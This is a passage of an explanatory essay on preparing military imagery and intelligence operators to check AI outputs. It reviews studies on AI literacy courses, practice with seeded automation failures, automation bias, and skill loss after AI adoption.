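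The job-based test had questions about what was wrong or what to do in naval situations. In one situation, an AI model predicts landing gear failures, and someone is comparing its predictions with engineers' maintenance reports. Many of the reports contain only vague phrases such as "mechanical issue". The correct answer is that the model may struggle to learn useful patterns because its training labels are inconsistent. To get this right, a trainee must understand how bad labels produce bad predictions, but does not need to know the name of any algorithm.

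If the job-based test works better, it could be because the questions demand more reasoning or because they are set in the Navy. Bogart and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. If the reasoning matters, an armed force could give imagery analysts and robot operators the same questions. If the setting matters, each trade needs its own set, which people who know the trade should write. AI specialists wrote the naval scenarios, and no naval expert reviewed them.

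The second run ended with a competition against five ISR specialists who hadn't taken the course and were in roughly their first four years of service. Four of the tasks involved AI, including the scenario test.

Another task was to collect images for an intruder detector. Competitors read about ground robots that would guard a site, then took smartphone photographs from the robots' point of view. They organised the photographs on a laptop and described each one in a spreadsheet. This comes close to the skill that teaching operators how AI works is meant to build, because competitors have to foresee what the detector will need before it exists. Someone who takes every picture at chest height and in good light has not thought about where the robot's camera sits or when intruders come. In a third task, competitors answered open questions about their choices and difficulties.

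The remaining task covered most of the labelling cycle on a small scale. Each competitor drove a robot for three minutes around an enclosed space containing objects such as footballs and took pictures with its camera. They then selected and labelled their images, and used them to train a YOLO detector to find the objects. The scored model was therefore an object detector, although Bogart and colleagues describe the aim of such tasks as training a "navigation model".

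The competition scored each model by the best F1 it reached at any threshold. A model that scores 0.8 at one threshold and 0.5 at another therefore gets 0.8, even if the person who trained it would have picked the worse threshold. Competitors who collected poor images could use a reserve set of usable ones. Both rules are fair in a competition, but they hide the effects of choosing a bad threshold or collecting the wrong images, mistakes that a knowledgeable operator ought to avoid.

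### Better quiz scores, flat literacy scores

Scores on the module quizzes improved clearly (p = 0.0002 in the second run), but general literacy scores did not improve significantly in either run (p = 0.165 and p = 0.28). It is unclear how many people took the literacy test after the first run. The paper's text gives three, because of a scheduling mishap, while a table gives twelve.

The second run is easier to interpret, because all 13 trainees took the general test before and after. But with only 13 people, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an average gain only if the gain is about 0.85 standard deviations of the individual changes, which is large for any course. The trainees may have learned a moderate amount that the comparison was too small to detect. The quiz results could instead overstate learning, because trainees answered the same questions twice and may have remembered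 some of them.

The general test's results by topic are more informative than the total score. Trainees improved most on choosing appropriate tools and on the limitations of AI, but they did significantly worse on data literacy after the course than before it. This seems to weaken an argument that relies so heavily on understanding data. Bogart and colleagues explain that the questions were about the details of handling datasets, and that the course gave practice in those skills without emphasising the terms. They may be right. The scenario test could have helped settle this, but trainees took it only after the course, so it can't show whether they learned anything.

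A general test can penalise trainees for learning a useful lesson. One question asked about the worst problem with "black box" AI, whose inner workings users can't see. Trainees did worse on it after the course, and the most common wrong answer was that people may trust the system's decisions without question. The researchers found that answer plausible and removed the question, but anyone training operators to check AI would probably want to mark the answer correct.

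### Ten people and nine correlations

If knowledge of AI helps people do AI-related work, those with higher test scores should also do better on the practical tasks. Bogart and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation and 0 is no correlation.

| Competition task | General literacy test | Module quizzes | Scenario test |
|---|---|---|---|
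| Written explanations | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Collecting images | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Training a detector (best F1) | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

All nine correlations are positive, as expected if the argument is right, and the two highest are for the scenario test. The researchers conclude from this that educators should consider testing people on realistic job scenarios instead of abstract knowledge. The advice is sensible, but the correlations support it only weakly.

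Only ten people had complete scores, and with a sample that small, a correlation must reach about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. Only one of the nine correlations does. The paper describes the correlation of 0.61 between the scenario test and the detector score as significant, but its p-value is about 0.06. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.90, so the true relationship could be anywhere from absent to very strong.

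The scenario test's lead over the general test is also uncertain. On the detector task, a difference as large as the one between correlations of 0.61 and 0.43 would often arise by chance in a group this small (p is above 0.4 on a standard test for overlapping correlations). The lead on written explanations is more convincing, with a p-value of about 0.02 before correcting for multiple comparisons. But the scenario test and the explanation task both ask people to reason about AI scenarios on paper, so a high correlation between them is weak evidence about hands-on work.

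The paper's text also contradicts its table. According to the text, the general test was the better predictor of the written explanations. In the table, it was the worse predictor of the explanations but the better predictor of image collection. Another sentence in the paper links the general test weakly to image collection, which fits the table, so the text probably names the wrong task in the earlier claim. If so, abstract knowledge was the better predictor on the task that required people to anticipate what a model would need, though with ten people that lead could also be chance.

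Even a firm correlation wouldn't show that AI knowledge caused the better performance, because trainees who read carefully, work hard or already know computers are likely to do well on every written test and most practical tasks. The results also provide no evidence about ISR personnel. The ISR specialists never took the module quizzes, so the ten people with complete scores must all have been trainees.

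### The comparison with ISR specialists

Bogart and colleagues promised to report the full competition results elsewhere. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Prepares Navy Robotics Specialists for the Age of AI* says the trainees "significantly outperformed" the comparison group, including on the task of training an AI model, but gives no scores. The Office of Naval Research's compendium covers a third run of the course, which included soldiers, Marines and members of the Coast Guard as well as sailors. It reports that trainees were better than a comparison group at learning, troubleshooting and operating unfamiliar robots, but also omits the figures. Both organisations have a stake in the course, so readers need the scores to judge how large the advantage was.

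The scores still wouldn't show what produced the advantage, because the trainees had spent six weeks with robots and the ISR specialists had not. A skilled driver gets more useful pictures in three minutes, and better pictures make a better detector, regardless of what the driver knows about AI. To isolate the effect of the AI modules, the developers would have to give everyone the robotics course, then randomly assign half to the modules and the rest to the same number of hours of extra robot practice. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% probability would take about 128 people. The Office of Naval Research's *Training for Enlisted Robotics Operator / Maintainers* limits each session to 18 people, so the experiment would need eight sessions.

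The sponsor seems to regard the question as open. After three runs, its compendium still listed as a project goal finding out whether teaching operators about AI affects performance, and what kind of teaching does.

None of the published scores measures how well competitors checked AI outputs. According to the university's account, competitors used their detectors to help find an object in long reels of video, which is close to what an imagery analyst does. A record of which detections they accepted or rejected, and which objects they found unaided, would be more useful to an ISR trainer than the detectors' F1, the only measure Bogart and colleagues report.

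### Measuring knowledge and judgement separately

Trainees' own reports of how much they learned are poor evidence of knowledge, though an armed force that can't run large experiments may be tempted to rely on them. For example, participants in the Navy's first run called the AI topics valuable, and the course's fact sheet lists greater confidence among its benefits. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies in which people rated their own AI literacy and also took a test. The correlation was 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.16, which suggests that people's self-ratings were almost unrelated to their test scores.

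All three studies behind that estimate come from one research programme that tested German-speaking adults. The largest carries 77% of the weight, and its reported correlation and p-value are inconsistent with each other. Verí discloses this and warns against treating the result as an estimate for people in general. The result is still enough to show that an armed force shouldn't use self-ratings in place of a test.

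Verí's wider review covers 24 publications and separates four abilities that courses and tests often mix: knowing about AI and using it, checking its claims, relying on it to the right degree, and controlling AI agents that take actions. A person may be good at one of these and poor at another.

Some of the reviewed studies support teaching general knowledge of AI. GLAT, a 20-question test of knowledge about generative AI, predicted how well people performed tasks with such a system better than their own ratings of their skill did. The comparison included 83 people, many more than the Navy's ten, but they came from higher education and their tasks were very different from examining drone video.

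In a study of 800 adults in Israel, those who knew more about how to evaluate knowledge claims involving AI, and about AI's effects on society, trusted generative AI less. Lower trust may be wise, but on its own it is only a shift in criterion. The study doesn't show whether better-informed people distrusted the outputs that deserved it.

The most relevant result comes from Lau and colleagues, who developed a questionnaire on whether people verify AI answers, want to understand them and reflect on how they use them. People with higher scores used more ways of checking, and judged factual claims more accurately in a task with help from a GPT model. A course could try to teach these habits directly, with only as much theory as people need to know what to check. But the study measured existing differences between people, so it doesn't show that training can create these habits.

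The only instrument Verí found that strongly covers relying on AI to the right degree is a questionnaire in which people describe their own behaviour. He rates the Navy scenario test strong on checking AI claims. That seems generous, judging by the landing gear question, in which people diagnose a fault already described to them. An operator's harder job is to notice that there is a fault. Verí acknowledges that he made the ratings without a second reviewer.

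He proposes that employers set a separate pass mark for each ability a job requires, so that a high knowledge score can't make up for failing to verify a claim. No study has tested whether this leads to better decisions about who is ready to work. Separate pass marks would at least prevent an ISR unit from certifying an analyst who can define overfitting but accepts every box the AI draws on an image without checking it.

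A unit could also directly test the central claim that knowledge helps people foresee faults. It would give trainees a description of an unfamiliar detector's training images and a list of 20 conditions, such as snow, dusk or a new camera angle. The unit would already know from testing that ten of these make the detector much worse and ten make little difference. Trainees would mark the conditions they expected to cause trouble, without seeing any of the detector's outputs. A trainee who marked all 20 would find every weakness but show no ability to tell the conditions apart, while one who marked eight of the weaknesses and three of the harmless conditions would have a d′ of about 1.4. Repeating the test after the course with a different detector would show whether trainees had become better at predicting faults or just more suspicious.

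## The case for practice with the system and its failures

The case for practice is that an analyst learns how far to trust her own detector in a particular situation by working with it and then finding out what was really there. She can't learn this from general lessons about AI.

In the valley, 18 of the detector's 67 boxes contained launchers. Suppose 20 of the boxes were on open ground, where 15 contained launchers, and 47 were along the treeline, where only 3 did. The analyst opens the raw image under one box and sees a blurred shape that is three times as likely to appear with a launcher as without one. On open ground, the shape raises the odds of a launcher from 3:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. At the treeline, it raises them from 3:44 to 9:44, or 17%. She should report the shape if it is on open ground and ask for an infrared pass if it is at the treeline.

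### Predicting, judging and learning the truth

In each round of practice, the trainee looks at a raw image before the detector runs and writes down what she expects it to do. She then sees its output, decides whether to accept it, learns what was really there and revises her idea of how the detector behaves.

Suppose a trainee is given an image of a long vehicle under netting. She predicts that the detector will draw no box, because the netting hides the outline, but it draws one and labels the vehicle a launcher. She accepts the label, and the answer sheet lists the vehicle as a fuel tanker. She now knows that this detector can find vehicles under netting and can mistake tankers for launchers. If she had seen the box before making her prediction, she would have no record of being wrong about the netting. Recording her predictions separately from her judgements of the labels also shows what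 she should practise next. If she predicts the detector's output well but keeps accepting tankers as launchers, she needs to study vehicles.

Telling analysts whether they were right is the hardest part of practice to arrange, because feedback on the job is patchy and lopsided. When an analyst accepts a box that the AI has wrongly drawn around logs, a drone may fly out and reveal the mistake, but when she rejects a box around a real launcher, usually nobody goes to look. Years of service could therefore teach her to reject more boxes without ever showing her the real launchers she missed. Practice images need answers from another source, such as a field exercise in which the unit parked the vehicles itself.

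Practice is also a slow way to learn error rates. If the detector is wrong about 3 of 10 practice images taken in snow, its true error rate in snow could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Thirty errors in 100 images would narrow the range to 21% to 40%, but few units have time for 100 images of every condition. It makes more sense to take the rates from the developers' tests and use practice to show trainees what the errors look like. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) describes similar advice from Muir, who modelled how people come to trust machines. Muir wanted users to learn how the automation works, see data on its competence and have ample chances to work with it.

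### Reading about an AI teammate or flying beside it

Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, compared practice to reading in a simulated ISR mission. Sixty university students and staff, all current or former video game players, each flew an aircraft in a computer game alongside a second aircraft controlled by software. Each pair had four minutes to classify as many targets as possible as neutral or hostile, and then identify the hostile targets' weapons. They could classify a target from a safe distance, but had to fly within range of a weapon to identify it. The AI teammate's aircraft withstood damage better than the human's, so it was better suited to identifying weapons.

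The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 20. The reading group received a six-page description of how the AI teammate planned its path and chose targets, and of its strengths and weaknesses. The practice group flew a training round beside the AI teammate, with nothing at stake. The control group learned only how to give the AI teammate commands. Everyone then flew four rounds with it and took a three-question quiz on what it would do in given situations.

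| | Control | Reading | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per round | 1,275 | 1,287 | 1,295 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 236 | 140 | 253 |
| Average quiz score (out of 3) | 1.50 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Right about a distant cluster or a single near target | 45% | 60% | 47% |
| Right about detours on the way to an area | 75% | 80% | 89% |
| Right about an area with six more targets than the others | 30% | 45% | 47% |

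Familiarisation changed people's strategy, making both the reading and practice groups more likely than the control group to send the AI teammate to identify weapons (p = 0.021). The difference was clearest in the first two rounds, after which the control group began to do the same. The control group was also practising with the AI teammate by then, so the experiment mostly measured the value of becoming familiar with it earlier.

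Reading and practice affected risk-taking differently. The reading group tended to hand all the dangerous work to the AI teammate. This reliably earned about 1,300 points, with 600 for identifying every target and 700 for bringing the human's aircraft back undamaged. To score much higher, a team had to finish early. The AI teammate couldn't identify all the weapons in time by itself, so the human had to take risks too. Bowers and colleagues conclude that reading made people too cautious to reach the top scores. The evidence for this is weak. The reading group's scores varied less, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.184), and the group had the highest average in the final round.

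The practice group was more willing to experiment. In the first two rounds, its members made more use of the mode in which the AI teammate sets its own priorities, and eight of them later called that mode effective, compared with two people in the other groups. Six people in the reading and control groups said they had hesitated to use it because they didn't understand it. However, the practice group also reported significantly more effort and frustration. Eight people in the reading group said they needed a round or two before they could use the document.

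Neither method clearly improved understanding or performance. The average scores were at most 20 points apart, and the differences in quiz scores were not significant (p = 0.37). If every question had two possible answers, as the published example did, guessing would have produced an average of 1.5, the same as the control group's.

The last quiz question comes closest to what an operator needs to know about a detector. The AI teammate favoured an area only if it held at least seven more targets than the next densest one, and the question was about an area with six more. More than half of each group got it wrong, including people who had read the rule. Participants said the formulas were too complex to use during the game. Watching a single round wouldn't have taught them the boundary either, unless it included cases on both sides. To teach operators where a system's behaviour changes, a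 trainer has to choose examples just either side of that point.

Among people who had read about the AI teammate or practised with it, previous experience with AI did not improve understanding of the system. Those with experience averaged 1.45 on the quiz, and those without averaged 2.11. Bowers and colleagues call the trend weak and suspect that the experienced participants relied on assumptions that did not fit this system. In the control group, the experienced participants did better. General knowledge of AI may help people guess when they have no specific information about a system, and hinder them when they do.

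The results don't show that practice helps people catch AI errors. The AI teammate followed fixed rules, the game seems to have contained no recognition errors, and sending a sturdier aircraft into danger divides work rather than checking it. Bowers and colleagues reasonably recommend combining a document, structured practice and free exploration, but no group in the experiment received all three.

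### Finding a soldier in camouflage

Dzindolet and colleagues used a task much closer to imagery analysis. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), students at Cameron University looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and said whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, then saw it make errors.

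According to Abbass and colleagues, people with no experience of the aid tended to rely on it even when their own judgement was better, while those who had worked with it and seen its errors tended to ignore it even when it was better. This under-reliance disappeared when people received continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own, even if they never saw its individual decisions.

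A likely explanation is that trainees notice the aid's mistakes but don't count their own. A trainee who sees the system miss a soldier in plain view may stop trusting it, even if she has missed twice as many soldiers herself. This is a serious problem for any course that only shows trainees an AI system's failures. Trainees should see their own error counts next to the system's.

A single overall comparison between a person and an aid also has a weakness, because it encourages people to follow whichever is better on average. In an invented example, a trainee and an aid both judge 100 slides.

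| | Slides | Trainee's errors | Aid's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 80 | 15 | 2 |
| Treeline | 20 | 5 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 10 |

Going by the overall totals, she should follow the aid, which would leave ten errors. The breakdown shows that following it on open ground and relying on herself at the treeline would leave only seven. Trainers therefore need to break feedback down by the conditions in which the system is strong or weak, so that trainees learn when to rely on it as well as how much.

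### Letting trainees see failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) of the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether seeing failures in training makes people check more. They had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, and excluded one for not following the instructions. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by calling up readings such as tank levels and gas flows. They also had two small side tasks to do at the same time.

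The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for one group, while for the other it gave no alarm for two of ten faults. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed this fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen failures in training. The groups were tiny (the percentages match eight people out of ten and two out of eleven), but the difference is still significant.

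When the aid failed to raise another alarm three faults later, 22% of the warned group and 18% of the exposed group missed the fault. The warned group had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the exposed group had learned in training. Exposure in training lets operators experience their first surprise in a classroom instead of on a mission over a convoy route.

The lesson did not carry over to other kinds of error. At the end of the test, the aid raised the alarm correctly but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with little difference between the two groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did no extra checking while the aid reported no fault.

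This supports the objection that practice teaches only the failures it includes. An analyst who has trained on false boxes may examine every box carefully but never look for launchers in the tiles without boxes. Bahner and colleagues reply that training should cover each function of the system and the ways it can fail. An ISR course would then need separate examples of false boxes, missed objects, wrong labels, and invented or omitted facts in summaries. A trainer could leave one type of failure out of the exercises and include it in the final test to see whether trainees catch it without practice.

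*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger experiment with 88 engineering students and the same kind of simulation. Half of them saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave every student a wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had already seen a failure followed this wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with nine of the other 44 (20.4%).

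After that single early failure, trust fell sharply among the students who worked with the aid for longer, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as trust returned. They called up 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% among students who had seen no failure, and did not take significantly longer. The evidence for this effect covers about two hours, however, and neither Berlin experiment tested people weeks later.

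Checking more often is not enough if people don't take in what they see. Of the eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had called up all the information that contradicted it, and four of those five couldn't recall that information correctly. A trainer could not detect this kind of lapse from a log of the images trainees opened, and should therefore ask them to state what the raw image shows before they accept or reject a box.

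Neither study reports how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so the results cannot show whether exposure made them better at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones or only more suspicious. Their extra checking suggests at least some improvement, because people who gather more evidence can usually judge more accurately. But the students had readings that could settle each question, whereas a blurred shape under netting may stay ambiguous however long an analyst looks at it.

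*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, is more pessimistic. It concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, meaning too little monitoring of automation, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices. This conflicts less with the Berlin experiments than it seems to. Simple practice can mean working for hours with an aid that is nearly always right, which may well make people check less. The Berlin experiments exposed people to the aid's failures, which reduced errors but did not eliminate them. The review also finds that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention. The Berlin side tasks were light compared with the work in a busy command post, so exposure to failures could help less there.

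### How many errors to plant

Trainers can place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the AI outputs instead of waiting for failures to occur naturally. The best ones are the system's own past errors, because an artificial mistake may be easier to spot or of a kind the system never makes. The National Academies recommended in 2022 that every military AI system have a repository where users and supervisors document erroneous and unexpected behaviour. These records could supply the errors for training exercises.

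Too many seeded errors in training can cause under-reliance. For example, a reviewer might tell right outputs from wrong ones with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and train on a set in which one output in five is wrong. If accepting a wrong output is as bad as overturning a right one, her best criterion for that set is c = ln(4) ÷ 2, or about 0.69, where 4 is the ratio of right outputs to wrong ones. With that criterion, she overturns 62% of the wrong outputs and 4.5% of the right ones.

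She then moves to a system that is wrong once in 50 outputs and keeps the same criterion. Out of 1,000 outputs, she corrects 12 of the 20 wrong ones but spoils 44 of the 980 right ones. The result contains 52 errors, when the AI alone would have made 20. The best criterion for the new rate is ln(49) ÷ 2, or about 1.95, which would leave 18 errors. (If a wrong output is much more costly than a wrongly overturned one, the best criterion is lower.)

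The solution is to teach what errors look like separately from how common they are. A course can begin with a set of outputs that contains many errors, then move to longer sessions with errors at the rate operators will meet in service. Trainees should get feedback both when they accept a wrong output and when they reject a correct one. The first part may not need to be long, since one failure was enough to change behaviour in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues. The exercises should also include correct outputs that look wrong, so that a trainee who rejects everything odd gets a poor score.

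Planting errors during live operations would test operators under real conditions, but a fake launcher that the analyst misses could reach the commander's map. Anyone who does this needs a reliable way to remove every planted error before the reports go out. Using recorded missions would be safer.

### When the system changes

A software update can make a useful lesson harmful. Suppose a new version of the launcher detector draws only 12 boxes along the treeline, and 9 of them are real launchers. The blurred shape that had a 17% chance of being a launcher there now has a 90% chance. An analyst who still relies on her experience with the old version will dismiss real launchers, and her confidence in that experience will make her harder to correct.

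Performance can also drop without an update, when a system is used in conditions that its training data didn't cover. The National Academies committee found that the US Defense Department had no process for periodically checking its AI for such drops, or for telling operators how well a model suited the current problem. It recommended that the department track software changes and their unintended effects on people's work, and ask users for feedback after updates.

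Operators can retrain for a new version of the system without repeating the whole course. A unit can run the old and new versions on the same set of images with known answers and have operators practise on the ones where the versions disagree. If the versions differ on 60 of 1,000 images and each takes 30 seconds to review, the practice takes half an hour, which is manageable even if new versions arrive every month. The unit has to add images from the current area of operations regularly, because testing on an old set can't reveal failures in a new place.

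Summaries are harder to compare because a language model may change its wording without changing the facts. A unit could keep a set of documents containing 20 facts a commander would need, and count how many each version of the model omits or gets wrong in its summary. Operators would then practise on the summaries with new omissions, using the source documents to find what is missing.

The National Academies suggest preparing teams for unforeseen failures through perturbation training, in which a trainer deliberately disrupts a task and the team has to adapt. They say that teams need to train with both accurate and inaccurate AI to cope when a system fails, and that simulations can include events too rare to meet in ordinary work. The evidence for perturbation training comes mainly from human teams, where it has sometimes worked better than having members learn one another's jobs. The National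 Academies ask for experiments to test whether this benefit carries over to work with AI, and for research on when varied practice is better than drilling a standard procedure.

Practice with failures can achieve only so much by itself. In the Berlin experiments, students spent a session of about four hours learning to find and manage faults without the automated aid before they used it. In the larger experiment, they also had to pass a 45-minute test of that skill. Seeing the aid fail reminded them to use an ability they already had. An operator who can't recognise a launcher in a raw image would come away from the same training with more doubts about the detector and no way to settle them.

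## The case for keeping the skill of doing the task without AI

Supporters of unaided practice want armed forces to first protect operators' ability to read a raw image or weigh the report behind a summary, because the other kinds of training depend on it.

In the valley, 3 of the 47 boxes along the treeline contained launchers, so each box had a 6% chance of containing one. Opening the raw image doesn't improve that estimate if the analyst can't tell a launcher from a log pile. If she recognises a detail that is thirty times as likely to appear when a launcher is present, the odds rise from 3:44 to 90:44, or 67%, compared with 17% for the blurred shape. She also needs to recognise launchers unaided when she searches the 933 tiles without boxes, where she has no detections to guide her.

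### How automation removes practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses process plants and aircraft cockpits, explains why people lose such skills just as the skills become more important. Engineers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the rest to people, who mostly watch the machine and take over when it fails. A failure usually means something unusual is happening, so whoever takes over needs more skill than average. But skills fade without use, so even an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may no longer be skilled enough to do so.

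Knowledge also depends on practice. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge doubted that classroom theory would stick without practical exercises, so a course on AI may not be able to replace practice. She also worried that the automated systems of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

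Imagery analysts are most at risk of losing practice at searching. *Application of the Augmented Operator Function Model for Developing Cognitive Metrics* (Paul, Fendley and Gibbs, 2013), a study for the US Air Force, puts the share of an analyst's time spent finding items of interest at 80%. If that figure is even roughly right, a detector that takes over the search removes most of the hours in which analysts used to learn what ordinary ground looks like.

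An analyst who reviews only flagged tiles also loses track of the scene. Someone who has watched the valley all morning knows that a tractor left the tracks in the clearing at nine, while someone who opens a single tile at noon can't explain them. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

She recommended a short period of manual control in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, practice on a simulator. She added that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Her argument is persuasive, but she gives no rate at which skills decline. The studies she cites on manual control compare experienced operators with beginners, so they show how much skill operators could lose but not how quickly.

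### Taxi drivers, bus drivers and imagery analysts

In *Human-On-The-Loop*, Arthur, Ayers and colleagues apply this argument to imagery analysis. Three of them are from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency for imagery and mapping, and the fourth is from MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. They predict that analysts who examine less imagery will become less sensitive to "signatures", the faint signs that reveal an activity. They want machines to help locate objects, but they oppose systems in which people "simply validate the results".

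Analysts have been compared to London taxi drivers, who have more grey matter than bus drivers in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in spatial memory. Taxi drivers work out their own routes, while bus drivers follow fixed ones, much like an analyst who goes from one yellow box to the next. The comparison fits the idea that finding your own way builds knowledge that following a route does not.

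The comparison of London taxi drivers with bus drivers doesn't show that experts lose a skill when a machine takes over. The bus drivers were not former taxi drivers who had switched to satellite navigation, and people with good spatial memory may be more likely to become taxi drivers. Arthur and colleagues also cite a later study by the same researchers whose title claims that learning London's layout drives the brain changes. That would answer the second objection but not the first. Remembering streets is also a different task from recognising a vehicle under netting.

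The taxi drivers were worse at forming new visual and spatial memories, which counts against the argument because an analyst with deep knowledge of one valley might be slower to learn another. The essay includes no measurements of analysts, and its prediction rests mainly on Bainbridge's reasoning.

### Reading an image without a box

An analyst reading a raw image starts with cues. A long shape under netting, for example, has a measurable length, a shadow that suggests its height, and perhaps tracks leading to it. Paul and colleagues describe a gap between the question, about things like threats to a convoy, and the data, which is pixels. The analyst has to connect the two.

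The analyst uses context to interpret what she sees. Fresh tracks are stronger evidence if last week's picture shows undisturbed snow, and weaker if a logging company works in the valley. She then considers other explanations, such as a fuel tanker, a timber truck or a decoy, and how to tell them apart. A timber truck should have cut trees nearby. A decoy may have no tracks, or give off no heat when an engine should be running.

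Sometimes an image doesn't show enough detail to identify an object. In a satellite image with 30 cm of ground per pixel, a truck 2.5 metres wide is about eight pixels across. That may be enough to tell the truck from a car, but not to tell launch tubes from a fuel tank. The right report is then "long vehicle, type unknown", with a request for a closer look. An analyst who has only accepted or rejected the AI's labels may not think of this answer, particularly if the software has no button for it.

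A trainer can test all of this with raw images without detection boxes. The trainee writes down what she sees, the best competing explanation and what evidence would change her mind. Some images should be too coarse or obscured to settle the question, so that "can't tell" is the correct answer.

### Tracing a summary to its sources

The equivalent skill for generated text is tracing each claim to the report it came from. Two US intelligence directives from 2015 already describe the habits this requires. Under ICD 203, on analytic standards, analysts should describe how credible their sources are, explain uncertainty, separate information from judgement and consider alternatives. ICD 206 requires finished analysis to cite its sources. A sensor operator's quick message about a moving vehicle probably isn't covered by either directive, but the same method works for it.

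Suppose a language model produces this summary: "Multiple sources confirm that three launchers moved into the valley on 4 May." The analyst splits the sentence into claims and opens the reports that the model cites.

| Claim | What the original reports contain | Corrected claim |
|---|---|---|
| Three launchers | A drone team saw three long vehicles, "possibly launchers" | Three vehicles that may be launchers |
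| Moved in on 4 May | The drone filmed them already parked on 4 May | Present on 4 May, arrival date unknown |
| Multiple sources | An ally's report repeats the drone team's report | One sighting |

Every citation in the summary leads to a real report, so an analyst who checked only that the reports existed would find nothing wrong. The error with the second source is the hardest to catch, because she has to read far enough into the ally's report to see where its information came from.

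This procedure can't find omissions, since a missing fact has no sentence to trace. To find those, she has to take a few original reports and check whether their main points are in the summary. Here, that might turn up a fourth report, in which an infrared pass found three cold vehicles that could be decoys. If there are too many reports to read, she should start with any that contradict the summary's conclusion.

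### Evidence that people lose skills

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can draw boxes around suspicious tissue on the live video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

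Random assignment determined only which colonoscopies used AI once the centres had it, so it did not make the periods before and after AI's introduction comparable. Some accounts still treat the findings as proof. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on AI and deskilling, describes the colonoscopies as randomly assigned and concludes that exposure to AI substantially reduced the doctors' abilities.

Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the four centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Between those periods, the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Budzyń and colleagues list this among their limitations, along with the lack of data on how long doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of advanced growths found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile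 with a real loss of skill. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

In the same study, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. A change in the patients or the pace of work would be a simpler explanation for both this fall and the fall in unassisted detection, though the doctors may have lost more skill than the AI could make up for.

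A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% afterwards. Adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12), where 1 means no change. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval, although the two studies counted different growths. The seven less experienced doctors showed no significant loss either, but they were still gaining experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

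Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The drop may be a temporary lapse in attention among people used to seeing the AI's boxes. DELTA's detector seems to run on only a small share of the video streams, so its operators may move between aided and unaided viewing in the same shift, as the Polish doctors did. If the problem is attention, a few minutes of unaided searching at the start of a shift might help more than a refresher course.

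There is little medical evidence beyond these two studies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

The evidence is stronger that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading. After 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. In a study by Shen and Tamkin, which *Brainrot* summarises, novice programmers with AI help understood code less well and were worse at finding faults in it. The effect was largest in people who used the help passively.

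*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once that help was removed. This may be partly because weaker solvers ask for more help.

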